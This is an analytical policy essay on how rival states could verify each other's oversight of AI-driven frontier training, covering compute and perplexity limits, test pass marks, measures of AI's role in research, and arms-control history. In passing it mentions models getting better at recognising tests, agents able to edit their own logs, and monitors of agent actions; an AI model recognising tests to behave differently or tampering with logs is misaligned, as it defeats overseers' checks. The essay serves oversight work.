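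Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, has the same weakness. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity and suggested shared limits that they would not cross until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. Unlike a compute limit, a perplexity limit would account for more efficient training, because a method that improved the model's predictions would bring it closer to the limit.

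In December, Anthropic's chief science officer welcomed the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), but noted that perplexity ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports his figures, in which OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicts text better than its o3 but scores lower on Anthropic's general measure of ability (137 against 149). A perplexity limit would have stopped the weaker model first. It might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models with unintended aims.

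The draft's limit on total computing also covers reinforcement learning. However, its limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training applies to each run, so a company could avoid it by splitting one long run into several unless the states added up successive rounds.

Companies can also manipulate a metric. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, says that perplexity measured per token (a word or piece of a word) makes Anthropic's models look better than OpenAI's because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that developers could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would understate its ability. They still think a perplexity limit is harder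 to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because the limit uses a concrete number.

Whether country B should prefer a fixed limit on training in country A or case-by-case approval by A's regulator depends on how much B trusts that regulator. Suppose, for illustration, that developers in A plan ten dangerous training runs, and that a limit would stop six of them, a genuine regulator nine and a sham regulator none. The regulator would then stop more runs than the limit, on average, only if the chance that it is genuine is above two-thirds. B would therefore prefer the regulator if A is an ally and B puts that chance at 80 per cent, but the limit if A is a rival and B puts it at 50 per cent.

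A fixed limit also requires the rival country to sign a treaty. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their proposed treaty doesn't exist, and that it would mean giving up the American lead and some useful AI. A higher limit would be easier to accept but would stop fewer dangerous runs.

A fixed delay would burden companies less than a ban. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes one in its principles for AI legislation. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. No official would have to assess anything, but B would have to know whether the model was used to serve customers or do research during those days, and chip records alone might not show that.

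### Tests with published pass marks

States could keep their regulators but tell them in advance which results require a refusal. In Scher's example, computer code may make up no more than 5 per cent of the training data, and the finished model must score below a set mark on tests of AI research ability. These limits are meant to prevent models that could automate AI research. Developers already do something similar, according to the Frontier Model Forum, by specifying in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards. In one test, novices attempt a simulated part of a biological attack with and without a model's help, to measure how much the model improves their success rate.

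Suppose a published rule requires country A's regulator to refuse further training of any model that completes more than 40 per cent of an agreed set of research tasks. The regulator approves further training of a model, but country B's experts repeat the test on the same model and get 55 per cent. B can tell that the regulator broke the rule without knowing who reviewed the file or what was said in private, because the test is repeatable and its result determines the decision.

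Close results are harder. A test with *n* tasks, on which a model succeeds a share *s* of the time, has a standard error of

√(*s*(1 − *s*) ÷ *n*)

With 200 tasks and a success rate of 40 per cent, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. Two honest teams would typically differ by about 5 points, so one could measure 38 per cent and approve while the other measured 43 per cent. With 2,000 tasks, the typical difference falls to about 1.5 points. The treaty would need tests with many tasks or a margin below the pass mark.

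B would also have to be sure that A had not submitted a weaker model for testing. MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research describes secure hardware that would run only code both sides had approved and check that the tested model was the one in training or use. This hardware would raise the same doubts about chip security as the compute ledger.

Published tests can't cover every danger. Pachocki expects the next generation of models to have important new abilities, doesn't know what they will be, and warns that developers may not be testing for them. A low score also shows only that a model failed the test on that occasion. Scher points out that nobody can yet establish the upper limit of a model's abilities, and that models are getting better at recognising tests. Nobody can test a successor before it exists, so the regulator would have to test the current model before the training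 run and saved copies of the successor at agreed pauses. It could therefore approve the run only one stage at a time.

Some published criteria are also too vague for outsiders to check. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that in November the company told investors it had met this threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. According to a document dated the day before, its newest model had not met the threshold, though this was somewhat uncertain. Zinner explains that both statements can be true because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. But B could not confirm either statement by repeating a test.

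The states could limit what they give up by making the pass marks a minimum. A's regulator would have to refuse any run that failed, but could also refuse one that passed if its examiners saw a danger the tests had missed. A's companies would complain about unpredictable refusals, and A's government might use refusals to favour one company over another. B would still only need to check that the regulator never approved a run that had failed.

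## Whether outsiders can tell that AI is driving the training

An agreement on AI-driven training has to specify which runs it covers, and country B must be able to tell whether a run in country A is covered. If A's companies can pass off an AI-driven run as ordinary engineering, A's regulator never has to review it.

Researchers who propose verification by monitoring chips mostly avoid this problem. They assume that the training runs that matter are large, so B can detect them without knowing who designed them. The plan by Baker and colleagues, for instance, covers only work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for months. Critics reply that whether a run is AI-driven depends on who wrote the code, designed the experiments and made the decisions, and that a chip does the same arithmetic whether a person or an AI agent wrote the program. They also suspect that much of the work behind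 a dangerous successor could be done on a few chips before any large run begins.

### Where AI does the work

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into finding ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI can also write training data and help decide when to launch the main run. The table shows the traces each kind of work leaves.

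| Step | What AI might do | Traces inside the company | What B could see from the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Propose experiments and rank them | Agents' logs, research notes | Almost nothing |
| Code | Write the training program | The history of changes to the code | Nothing |
| Experiments | Train and compare small models | Job records, results | Large experiments only |
| Data | Write or select training text | The dataset and the instructions that produced it | Chip-hours, but not their purpose |
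| Evaluation | Test saved copies of the successor | Test transcripts | Chip-hours, but not who read the results |
| Launch decision | Recommend the run or start it | Approval records, agents' permissions | When the run began |

The leading companies already use AI for most of this work. A paper by Chan and colleagues on an intelligence explosion quotes OpenAI as saying that agents help to train, evaluate and secure its future models. Google told a source cited in the paper that it uses AI in almost all coding, technical design and research ideation, though to different degrees. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80 per cent in May 2026. Companies still need human researchers, since OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

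Once inside a company, B's experts might find AI-driven research easier to reconstruct than human research. Agents produce long logs of what they did and often of how they reasoned, whereas human researchers can have ideas without recording them. A company can also monitor its agents constantly, which few employees would tolerate. But the company keeps the logs, and B would have to make sure that nobody had edited them. The code's history doesn't reliably show whether an agent wrote it, because an engineer can submit an agent's work under her own name. The coding company Cursor has proposed a standard for labelling AI-written code, but it relies on people to label their code honestly.

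The most direct check would be Scher's proposal to have software scan AI models' inputs and outputs for signs of AI research. Agents or their users could disguise the work, much as people now disguise forbidden requests. The software would also have to cover nearly every chip, because running a finished model takes relatively few. Suppose a company's research agents need 2,000 of the 100,000 chips in a data centre, or 2 per cent. They could run on the 5 per cent that a fairly good compute ledger might leave unaccounted for.

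### How few chips the research needs

The critics' best evidence is Barnett (2025), *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Barnett, who works at MIRI, identified 36 innovations that developers used to train two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. He estimated from the original papers how much computing each innovation took to develop. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight H100 chips. A separate limit on total computing, set at what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, would also have allowed about half of the innovations.

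Eight H100s fit in a single server. At 40 per cent of peak speed, they would perform 10²¹ FLOP, roughly the GPT-2 limit, in less than four days. Scher thinks clusters of this size are effectively undetectable, and MIRI's own draft treaty would let people keep undeclared clusters twice as powerful. A secret laboratory wouldn't need hidden chips if it could use computing time at a declared site. In the earlier example of a 100,000-chip data centre, one per cent of the computation would be enough for about 3,100 experiments of 10²¹ FLOP.

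Barnett's figures probably understate what companies spent, because published papers leave out failed experiments and often the later work of proving that a method holds up in large models. He also had to omit the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and he looked only at pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. However, researchers working under a limit would try to waste less.

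Excluding innovations that needed almost no computation, the computing used also rose about 2.5-fold a year, and the power of the hardware roughly doubled each year. If those trends continued to 2028, a typical innovation would need around 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors would be more likely to find 1,000 chips than eight, although Scher and Thiergart worried about having to monitor sites with 5,000.

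Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give more support to those who favor monitoring chips. They set out to explain an earlier estimate that better methods had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small language model and measured how much more computing it then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements had each reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two, and together they had reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

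A much larger gain came from the transformer, and it depended on scale. To match a weak transformer, the older design it replaced (the LSTM) needed about 8 times as much computing. To match a stronger one, it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating to the budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

The switch to the transformer accounts for the factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data accounts for the factor of 3.7. All the other improvements counted contributed the remaining factor of 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the first two make up 88 per cent of the total. A laboratory that kept to small models would therefore miss most of the benefit.

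Both studies discuss the transformer, and they agree about it more than their conclusions suggest. Barnett estimates that its inventors used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Eight H100s could repeat all of those experiments in about three and a half hours. The idea took little compute to find, but it helped most in training runs that B could hardly miss.

Researchers still don't know how much a small laboratory can learn about large models. Scher cites industry researchers who say that many ideas work in small experiments and then disappoint at scale. But Gundlach and colleagues noticed the transformer's growing advantage using models with no more than 29 million parameters, so a secret laboratory could look for similar trends. Their extrapolation covers an enormous range, however, and Chan and colleagues find the evidence on such shortcuts mixed. A hidden team could probably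 draw up a good shortlist of ideas, but it would want a large cluster to find out which ones worked. B could see the final run on that cluster but couldn't tell who had designed it.

### Smaller frontier runs

Kaplan's December disclosure that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP weakens the case for watching only the largest runs. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, adds a statement by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, that many of these models used far less. According to backslashN, Anthropic says the figure includes reinforcement learning. The figure covers each model's training, so it presumably leaves out earlier experiments and the agents' earlier work.

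These runs are still far larger than an eight-chip experiment. Even a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 2,900 chips 100 days. Inspectors at a declared site could hardly miss that many chips, but it is close to the smallest project that Baker and colleagues designed their plan to catch.

backslashN is more worried about places nobody monitors. Plan A, a proposal for an international slowdown, relied on states monitoring every cluster large enough to make use of new training methods, so that researchers could safely publish them. If a frontier model needs fewer chips than Plan A's designers expected, an unmonitored cluster becomes useful sooner, though perhaps not for the very strongest models.

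The disclosure also revealed three models, from August, September and November, that Anthropic had not released. 机器之心 reports that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Outsiders learned this because Anthropic chose to publish a chart. A foreign state that judged AI's role in A's research from the models on sale would have been assessing the wrong models.

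### Putting a number on AI's role

Anthropic has published the most detailed estimate of how much AI contributes to a company's research. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 research tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents. It sorted them into 542 groups at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated AI's involvement on a scale from AL0 (none) to AL5 (fully autonomous).

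By this measure, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a high-level instruction, under supervision. Claude did no task fully autonomously. Including tasks in which Claude collaborated with people raises the share to more than 90 per cent. A rule limited to research that AI mostly leads would therefore not have applied to Anthropic in August, but one that included joint work with AI would have covered nearly everything the company did.

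Anthropic's use of Claude to rate Claude is an obvious weakness. Even a separate copy might share the company's assumptions about what counts as leading, or misread records that other Claude agents wrote. The sharp rise since February is probably real, because a constant bias in the ratings would not produce it, but the exact figure is less certain.

A company could also change such a figure without changing its research. Suppose a regulator counts tasks, and AI leads 26 out of 100. If the company splits each of the 26 into two, AI leads 52 out of 126, or 41 per cent. If it instead merges the original 26 in pairs, AI leads 13 out of 87, or 15 per cent. A treaty would need fixed rules on what counts as one task, and somebody would have to check that companies followed them.

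Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out two other measures, of how well people oversee the agents and how the company divides its computing. IT之家 gives some of the results. In August a live monitoring system examined more than a billion decisions by agents and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flagged around 100,000 conversations a week for further checks and passed about 50 of them to people. If A's regulator made human oversight a condition of approval, B would want to know what happened to the flagged conversations that weren't passed to people. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor figures like these, which would be better than only publishing them.

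In March, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 measures that companies and governments could track. The table lists six, with the researchers' judgement of how sensitive each would be to share.

| Measure | What a rise might show | Why it could mislead | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests of AI research | AI could do more of the work | Tests are tidier than real research | Low |
| Staff's estimates of how much AI speeds them up | AI is more useful | People misjudge their own productivity | Low |
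| Computing's share of research spending | Machines are replacing staff | Larger training runs also raise it | Moderate |
| Actions that agents may take without approval | People are checking less | Staff may not follow the written rules | Moderate to high |
| Share of chips running AI for the company's own staff | Agents do more of the research | Companies sort their chip use differently | High |
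| AI's part in major decisions | AI is shaping the research plan | Staff may play it down | High |

B would learn least about a particular run from the figures that companies would share most willingly, such as test scores and spending. A test score shows what a model can do, but not whether anyone used it in the run. Spending is also easy to misread. A company that spends $6 billion on computing and $2 billion on everything else spends 75 per cent of its budget on computing. If it doubles its computing spending to train a larger model, that share rises to 86 per cent, although people may be doing the same work as before.

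B could learn most from how a developer uses its chips, because it could check the developer's figure against the compute ledger. If a developer claimed that AI played a small part in its research, but a fifth of its chips were running models for its own staff, B would have good reason to ask questions. B would have to separate work for staff from work for customers, and the power readings that distinguish training from other work don't show that difference.

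Most of the 14 measures describe automation that has already happened. The measures can also miss the change that matters most. A project with 19 of its 20 steps automated still has to wait for the person who does the last one. When AI takes over that step, the automated share rises only from 95 to 100 per cent, but progress could suddenly become much faster. Companies would also collect most of the data themselves. Chan and colleagues warn that a company might understate AI's role to avoid government intervention, and they recommend that independent groups check the results. A company looking for investors has an incentive to overstate AI's role.

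A law might require companies to report at least some of this. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed that developers disclose how they use AI to build new models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reports that the October proposal would give Washington a closer look at AI's role. Such a law would help A's regulator find runs it should review. It would help B only if A agreed to share the disclosures, and B would still need a way to check that they were true.

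### Deciding what counts as self-improvement

Even perfect measurements would not settle where routine development ends and *recursive self-improvement* (AI systems building ever better AI systems) begins. Bodkin and colleagues point out that existing measures of automation set no clear threshold for how much is too much. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has started a series on the problem. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to distinguish routine development from recursive self-improvement and which arrangements of AI systems call for stronger safeguards.

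Asking about the arrangement is promising for B because an arrangement can include facts that an inspector could check. For example, an inspector could read and test the setting that controls whether agents can start a training run without a person's approval. But a person who approves every request without reading it would satisfy a rule requiring approval, so B would still have to judge whether the review was genuine.

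Other definitions are harder to apply. A broad one would cover any AI system that contributes meaningfully to building frontier models. The leading companies' tools already do this, so the definition would exclude almost nothing. A narrow one would require AI that could replace any researcher who works remotely. To apply it, B would need convincing tests of every kind of research work, and current tests concentrate on software. Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress seen from 2018 to 2024, comes closest to what B fears, but someone would have to estimate how fast the company would have moved without AI.

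A statement from an international meeting of AI scientists in Beijing says that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, but it doesn't define improvement. An AI system that makes another one run slightly faster has improved it, and engineers already use AI for that sort of work every day.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people from leading AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees were split on whether governments should set *red lines*, limits that should trigger a major response if a developer crosses them.

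Some doubts were about how red lines are worded. A forecasting researcher argued that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger behind it. For example, a score on a coding test is easy to check, but a model could reach it without being able to improve itself. Someone at a leading company expected checking compliance to be "a nightmare". Others worried that a limit set too early could block useful work, while one set too late might come after the danger. A former company researcher compared red lines to "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". B might accept such a supervisor, since it has little reason to trust a cleverer one in A.

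Sceptics of red lines often preferred transparency measures, such as compulsory reports on how far companies had automated their research. According to the paper's summary, almost all participants favoured such measures, but in its detailed results only five clearly preferred them to fixed limits. Reports would give A and B earlier warning, but B would still have to check them, much as it would have to check compliance with a limit.

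Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half also expected the most capable research systems to stay inside companies, and four expected public release. The other six thought it would depend on the company or on government action. Participants said a company might keep a system internal to preserve its advantage over competitors, or because chips are scarce and might be more profitable when used for its own research than for customers. Anthropic's three unreleased models fit that expectation, though a company may also hold a model back for a few months to test it.

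The study records opinions and can't establish how common they are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have cared more about the subject than those who didn't. The interviews also took place a year before Anthropic reported its 26 per cent figure. Still, participants who knew Chinese research circles reported widespread scepticism there about an intelligence explosion, which could matter for a treaty. If one government regards AI-driven research as an emergency and the other sees it as ordinary software engineering, they will struggle to agree on which runs need review.

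### What B could check today

Without A's cooperation, B could locate large data centres and read what A's companies say about themselves. It might conclude that a big training run was likely, but it would know very little about who had designed it.

If A let inspectors into declared sites, they could count the chips and probably confirm that a large training run was happening. They could not yet say with confidence how much of the other work at those sites was AI research. B would also have to trust A about small clusters elsewhere, where people or agents might be testing ideas later used in the run.

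Inside a company, B's experts could compare the agents' logs with the history of the code, test what the agents had permission to do, and ask staff to explain particular decisions. This could give them good evidence that AI had done much of the work. Measuring AI's exact contribution would be harder, as the uncertainty in METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests. B would also depend on the company to provide complete logs.

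A treaty could avoid much of this difficulty by treating every successor run by a leading developer as AI-driven unless the developer showed otherwise. Given what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report about their own work, that assumption would nearly always be right. B would then have to establish only that a large run existed and that A's regulator had received it, which the chip records can help to confirm. A's regulator would review some harmless runs unnecessarily. The states would also have to set the size threshold well below 10²⁶ FLOP, because a threshold at that level would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026. Inspectors would still miss research on a handful of chips at any threshold they could realistically enforce.

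## Whether states can give enough access, soon enough

Apart from spying, every way for one state to check another's regulator depends on the other state revealing something it would rather keep private. Some researchers think engineers can limit what it reveals to a yes or no answer. Sceptics expect a government racing its rival to reveal too little, or to reveal enough only after the new model is finished.

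### Why an honest state might refuse

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Rivals could save much of that by agreeing to keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse these agreements because inspectors would learn too much. An inspector who confirms that a military base has no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state that meant to comply could prove it by letting its rival inspect anywhere.

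In their model, A might arm in secret and chooses whether to open itself to monitoring. B can offer A a settlement or respond with war or an arms race. An agreement requires monitoring that meets two conditions. It must be informative enough that secret arming isn't worth the risk to A, and it must reveal so little else that B would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned. If B's own spies and satellites meet the first condition, the two states can agree without inspections. Otherwise they need a level of access that meets both conditions, and there may not be one.

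To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose A gains 10 points from a sham review that B never discovers, and loses 15 if B catches it. A will comply if B's chance of catching a sham is above 40 per cent. If the agreement is worth 6 points to B, B will keep it unless it could gain more than 6 from A's secrets.

| What A shows B | Chance B catches a sham | B's gain from A's secrets if they are easy to separate | B's gain if they are mixed with the evidence |
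|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations only | 10% | 1 | 2 |
| The review file with passages covered | 50% | 4 | 9 |
| The whole file and interviews | 80% | 8 | 15 |

If the secrets are easy to separate from the evidence, the redacted file supports an agreement, because state A would probably lose by cheating and state B would gain only 4 points by exploiting what it saw. If the secrets are mixed with the evidence, no level of access supports an agreement, even though both states would be better off with one.

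The model also implies that if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, even if the monitoring was imperfect. This result assumes that B never accuses an honest A of cheating, which is more realistic for missiles than for reviews. Coe and Vaynman accept that frequent false alarms would make agreement harder, and inspectors who have to judge whether a review was genuine would probably raise quite a few.

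### Palaces, battleships and missiles

Iraq shows how badly a refusal of access can be misread. It had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, whose job was to hide the weapons programmes and guard Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

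Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships but not their armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them and the naval treaties needed no inspections. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and only inspectors could have tracked that. Britain refused to admit inspectors because they would have seen how low its military stocks had fallen, which the head of its navy ministry called the "bareness of the cupboard".

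During the Cold War, the United States at first demanded the right to inspect Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept the same inspections at home. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed much more limited inspections. American inspectors monitored one Soviet factory with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

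Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases therefore matter, but secrecy did not necessarily cause all of that spending, because governments had other reasons to arm. Germany and Japan also eventually abandoned their limits for political reasons. The missile treaty is the most useful case for B, because the same two rivals failed to agree and then succeeded after narrowing the inspections.

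### What a review file would give away

Separating the evidence from the secrets would be harder at A's regulator than at a missile factory. The regulator's file may describe what the developer's models can do, where their security is weak and how the company trains them. The pages that best show a genuine review are often the most sensitive. For example, an examiner's objection that the AI agents could edit their own logs would also reveal to B's hackers a weakness that the developer might not have fixed everywhere.

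The file may also be in an office that A will never open. In the United States, for instance, the head of the National Security Agency decides which models the June executive order covers. A foreign inspector who wanted to see how officials reached that decision would need access to an intelligence agency, much as the inspectors in Iraq needed access to the office that protected Saddam.

*Dual Use Deception*, by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023), describes similar difficulties with other technologies that have both civilian and military uses. It compares missile silos, which are easy to recognise, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a weapon. Daley draws on this comparison and places AI data centres somewhere between the two. A review file seems closer to the fermenter, since B can't tell what it is for without looking inside.

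### How better analysis could make agreement harder

Daley argues that AI will make this trade-off worse, because the software that helps B detect cheating can also extract more secrets from the same access. Suppose A sends B only regular statements that its chips have stayed within the rules. B's analysts might use a year of these statements to work out how often a developer runs experiments. Gaps caused by broken equipment might show how reliable A's chips are. By adding electricity use, satellite images, job advertisements and published research, B could perhaps estimate when the next model was due. A would also have to worry about what a future AI system could learn from data B had stored.

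In Daley's account, A responds to its fear of spying by sharing less, which leaves B less sure that A is complying. Opponents of the agreement in B's parliament then use this doubt to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks require more access, so A becomes more worried about spying. A better monitoring system could therefore leave the two states further from agreement than a worse one.

Daley argues from the history of arms control and has no measurements of how much such statements would reveal. Better analysis can also make agreement easier. Satellites let the superpowers agree to limit long-range missiles without inspections. And if B's spies will discover a secret anyway, A loses little by showing it to an inspector. The effect probably depends on the secret. B can learn a data centre's size from orbit, but not how a company trains its models, so Daley's warning applies more strongly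 to the regulator's file than to a count of chips.

His remedy, which he calls *filterability*, is to let A check what B's inspectors collected, kept and passed on, instead of relying on their promise to ignore everything irrelevant. Researchers have found a way to measure and reduce leaks of irrelevant information in six small verification tasks, but nobody has shown that it would work for a whole treaty against a hostile state.

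### Revealing only compliance

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, makes the most developed case for optimism. It concludes that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could within a few years if they worked seriously on it; its summary table allows five. The paper deliberately assumes a pessimistic case, in which developers can spread training over many small sites, training methods improve quickly, and a treaty may have to cover even secret military uses of AI.

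The proposed scheme would work in four steps. While A's data centre runs, its equipment produces hashes of the code, data and results. The hashes could come from network taps or from *confidential computing*, a feature of some recent AI chips that lets two parties run a calculation on private data and see only the result. A then sends the encrypted originals to a neutral data centre that both states have helped to build and guard, perhaps in a third country. Computers there check that the originals match the hashes, then run tests that both states have approved. Finally, the facility reports to B only whether A complied.

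Some questions would need a human assessor, who could study the material inside the facility and send out a single yes or no. Harack and colleagues consider ways to stop assessors from passing on what they had seen, ranging from a ban on working for AI companies to years of living in isolation, though they think isolation would be unworkable in most cases.

This remedy is as much political as technical. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could in principle remove the trade-off if it reported only whether a state was complying. The CIA's infiltration of the inspections in Iraq shows why a state might not trust such a party. In the neutral data centre, both sides would rely mainly on equipment they had examined, and less on the loyalty of the staff.

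Even yes-or-no answers can reveal confidential information. If B could choose its questions freely, it might ask whether A's model had scored above 50 per cent on a hacking test, then above 75, and so on. Seven answers would be enough to find the score to within one percentage point. The two states would have to agree on the questions beforehand and limit how often B could ask them.

Several parts of the scheme remain untested, as the table shows.

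| What the scheme needs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Inspections of sensitive sites that don't reveal too much | Worked for missiles from 1988, but no rival states have tried them at AI data centres |
| Chips that keep data private | On sale, but researchers have broken similar protections |
| Devices that hash a data centre's traffic | Cankaya and colleagues have published a design, but no working device |
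| A data centre that both rivals trust | Nobody has built one, and Harack and colleagues know of no robust public solution to some of its security problems |
| Automatic tests of whether AI work obeys the rules | Early versions exist, but models are getting better at recognising tests |

Harack and colleagues estimated in 2025 that engineers might build and install the devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work. No government has yet announced such an effort, so the estimate hasn't been tested. They also say the scheme won't succeed without political will.

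Their scheme is also much better suited to checking chips than to checking officials. The neutral data centre could confirm that no one had altered the regulator's file since March and could repeat the tests. An assessor could read the objections and report whether the review looked genuine, but B would have to accept that judgement without seeing the reasons. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that a state can show its laws and enforcement record but would find it very hard to prove that no hidden order had overridden them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), another survey of verification methods, leaves out how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was enforcing its rules at home.

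### Ninety days from approval to model

Even if A grants enough access, B may get it too late. Suppose a 90-day training run starts on the day A's regulator approves it. The table uses the chemical weapons treaty's limits of ten days for an answer and eight for an inspection. The other delays are invented.

| Step | Quick case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator approves the run and it starts | Day 0 | Day 0 |
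| B notices a problem and questions A | Day 1 | Day 30 |
| A's time to answer runs out | Day 11 | Day 40 |
| B demands an inspection | Day 12 | Day 47 |
| The inspectors arrive | Day 13 | Day 48 |
| They report their preliminary findings | Day 21 | Day 56 |
| Experts finish repeating the disputed tests | Not needed | Day 70 |
| The governments agree that the run must stop | Day 28 | Day 91 |

In the slow case, the order to stop comes a day after the run has finished, even though nobody has wasted much time. B's analysts took a month to find a discrepancy in the chip records, its government took a week to decide on an inspection, and the two governments argued about the result for three weeks.

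By then B can do very little about the model. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. The largest open models fit into about one terabyte, so anyone with access could carry a copy out on a portable disk. A might delete every copy it had and still be unable to prove it. Daley similarly says that a regime that discovers a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning".

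The deadline is earlier than day 90 because the developer saves copies of the model throughout the run, and A could use one to finish the training somewhere else. If the run stops on day 28, A still needs 69 per cent of the planned computing, and B has a fair chance of noticing that much. If it stops on day 80, A needs only another 11 per cent, which B is less likely to notice.

A can also shorten the run by using more chips. If the work could be spread efficiently, 100,000 chips would finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in three days, a week before A had to answer B's first question. An inspection that began after such a run started could not stop it.

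### Notice, holds and late checks

Advance notice lets B start earlier. If A had to declare its approval 30 days before training began, the quick case in the table would end two days before the run started, and the slow case would end on the 61st day of training instead of the day after training finished. But notice doesn't oblige A to wait for an answer, so a dishonest regulator would stall until the 30 days were up.

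A *hold* would remove the reason to stall, because the run could not start until A had answered B's objections. B could abuse this by objecting to everything A's leading company proposed, so the treaty would have to limit the number and length of holds. If B could impose three holds a year of up to 30 days each, and A's regulator approved eight runs in a year, at least five would go ahead without delay. A would also need a way to settle objections that B refused to withdraw, or a hold would turn into a veto.

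One state could check that another has paused a training run without learning many secrets, because inspectors can confirm that chips have no power without knowing what they were going to compute. Barnett suggests that states switch off their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, as a last resort where they don't trust other monitoring. This would be expensive for a whole industry, but more tolerable if it applied only to the chips reserved for a single disputed run.

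Some researchers propose building the hold into the hardware, so that a run could begin only after several parties approved it digitally. According to Ansari, nobody has built a prototype, and designers haven't settled what should happen when a party doesn't respond. It also matters who controls the approval system. Harack and colleagues note that if A controls it, A can leave the agreement and keep using its chips. If B controls it, A might be unable to use its own chips after leaving, and a major power is unlikely to accept that from a rival.

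Checks after the fact are the easiest for A to accept. A could seal the file on the day of the approval, give B its hashes, and open it a year later. By then many of the training methods in it would be out of date, though it might still expose security weaknesses if the developer had kept using the same systems. But the penalty for a sham review would come a year late, and would hardly deter a government that expected the new model to give it a decisive lead.

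The two states could agree that B sees different parts of the file at different times. During a short hold before training, B would check the dates, the hashes and the chip-hours used for testing, which reveal fairly little about the model. This would show B whether any tests had taken place. B would read the examiners' objections a year later, and only then could it find out whether the tests had influenced anyone.

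### The case for relying on spies and strength

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject AI arms control altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. Dodge, a scholar at an American defence think tank, and Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several chip companies, argue that China would sign an AI treaty intending to break it, while American courts would make American companies obey. They consider meaningful verification almost impossible against an adversary, because the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could see. A footnote discloses that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, which Dodge and Hochberg edited.

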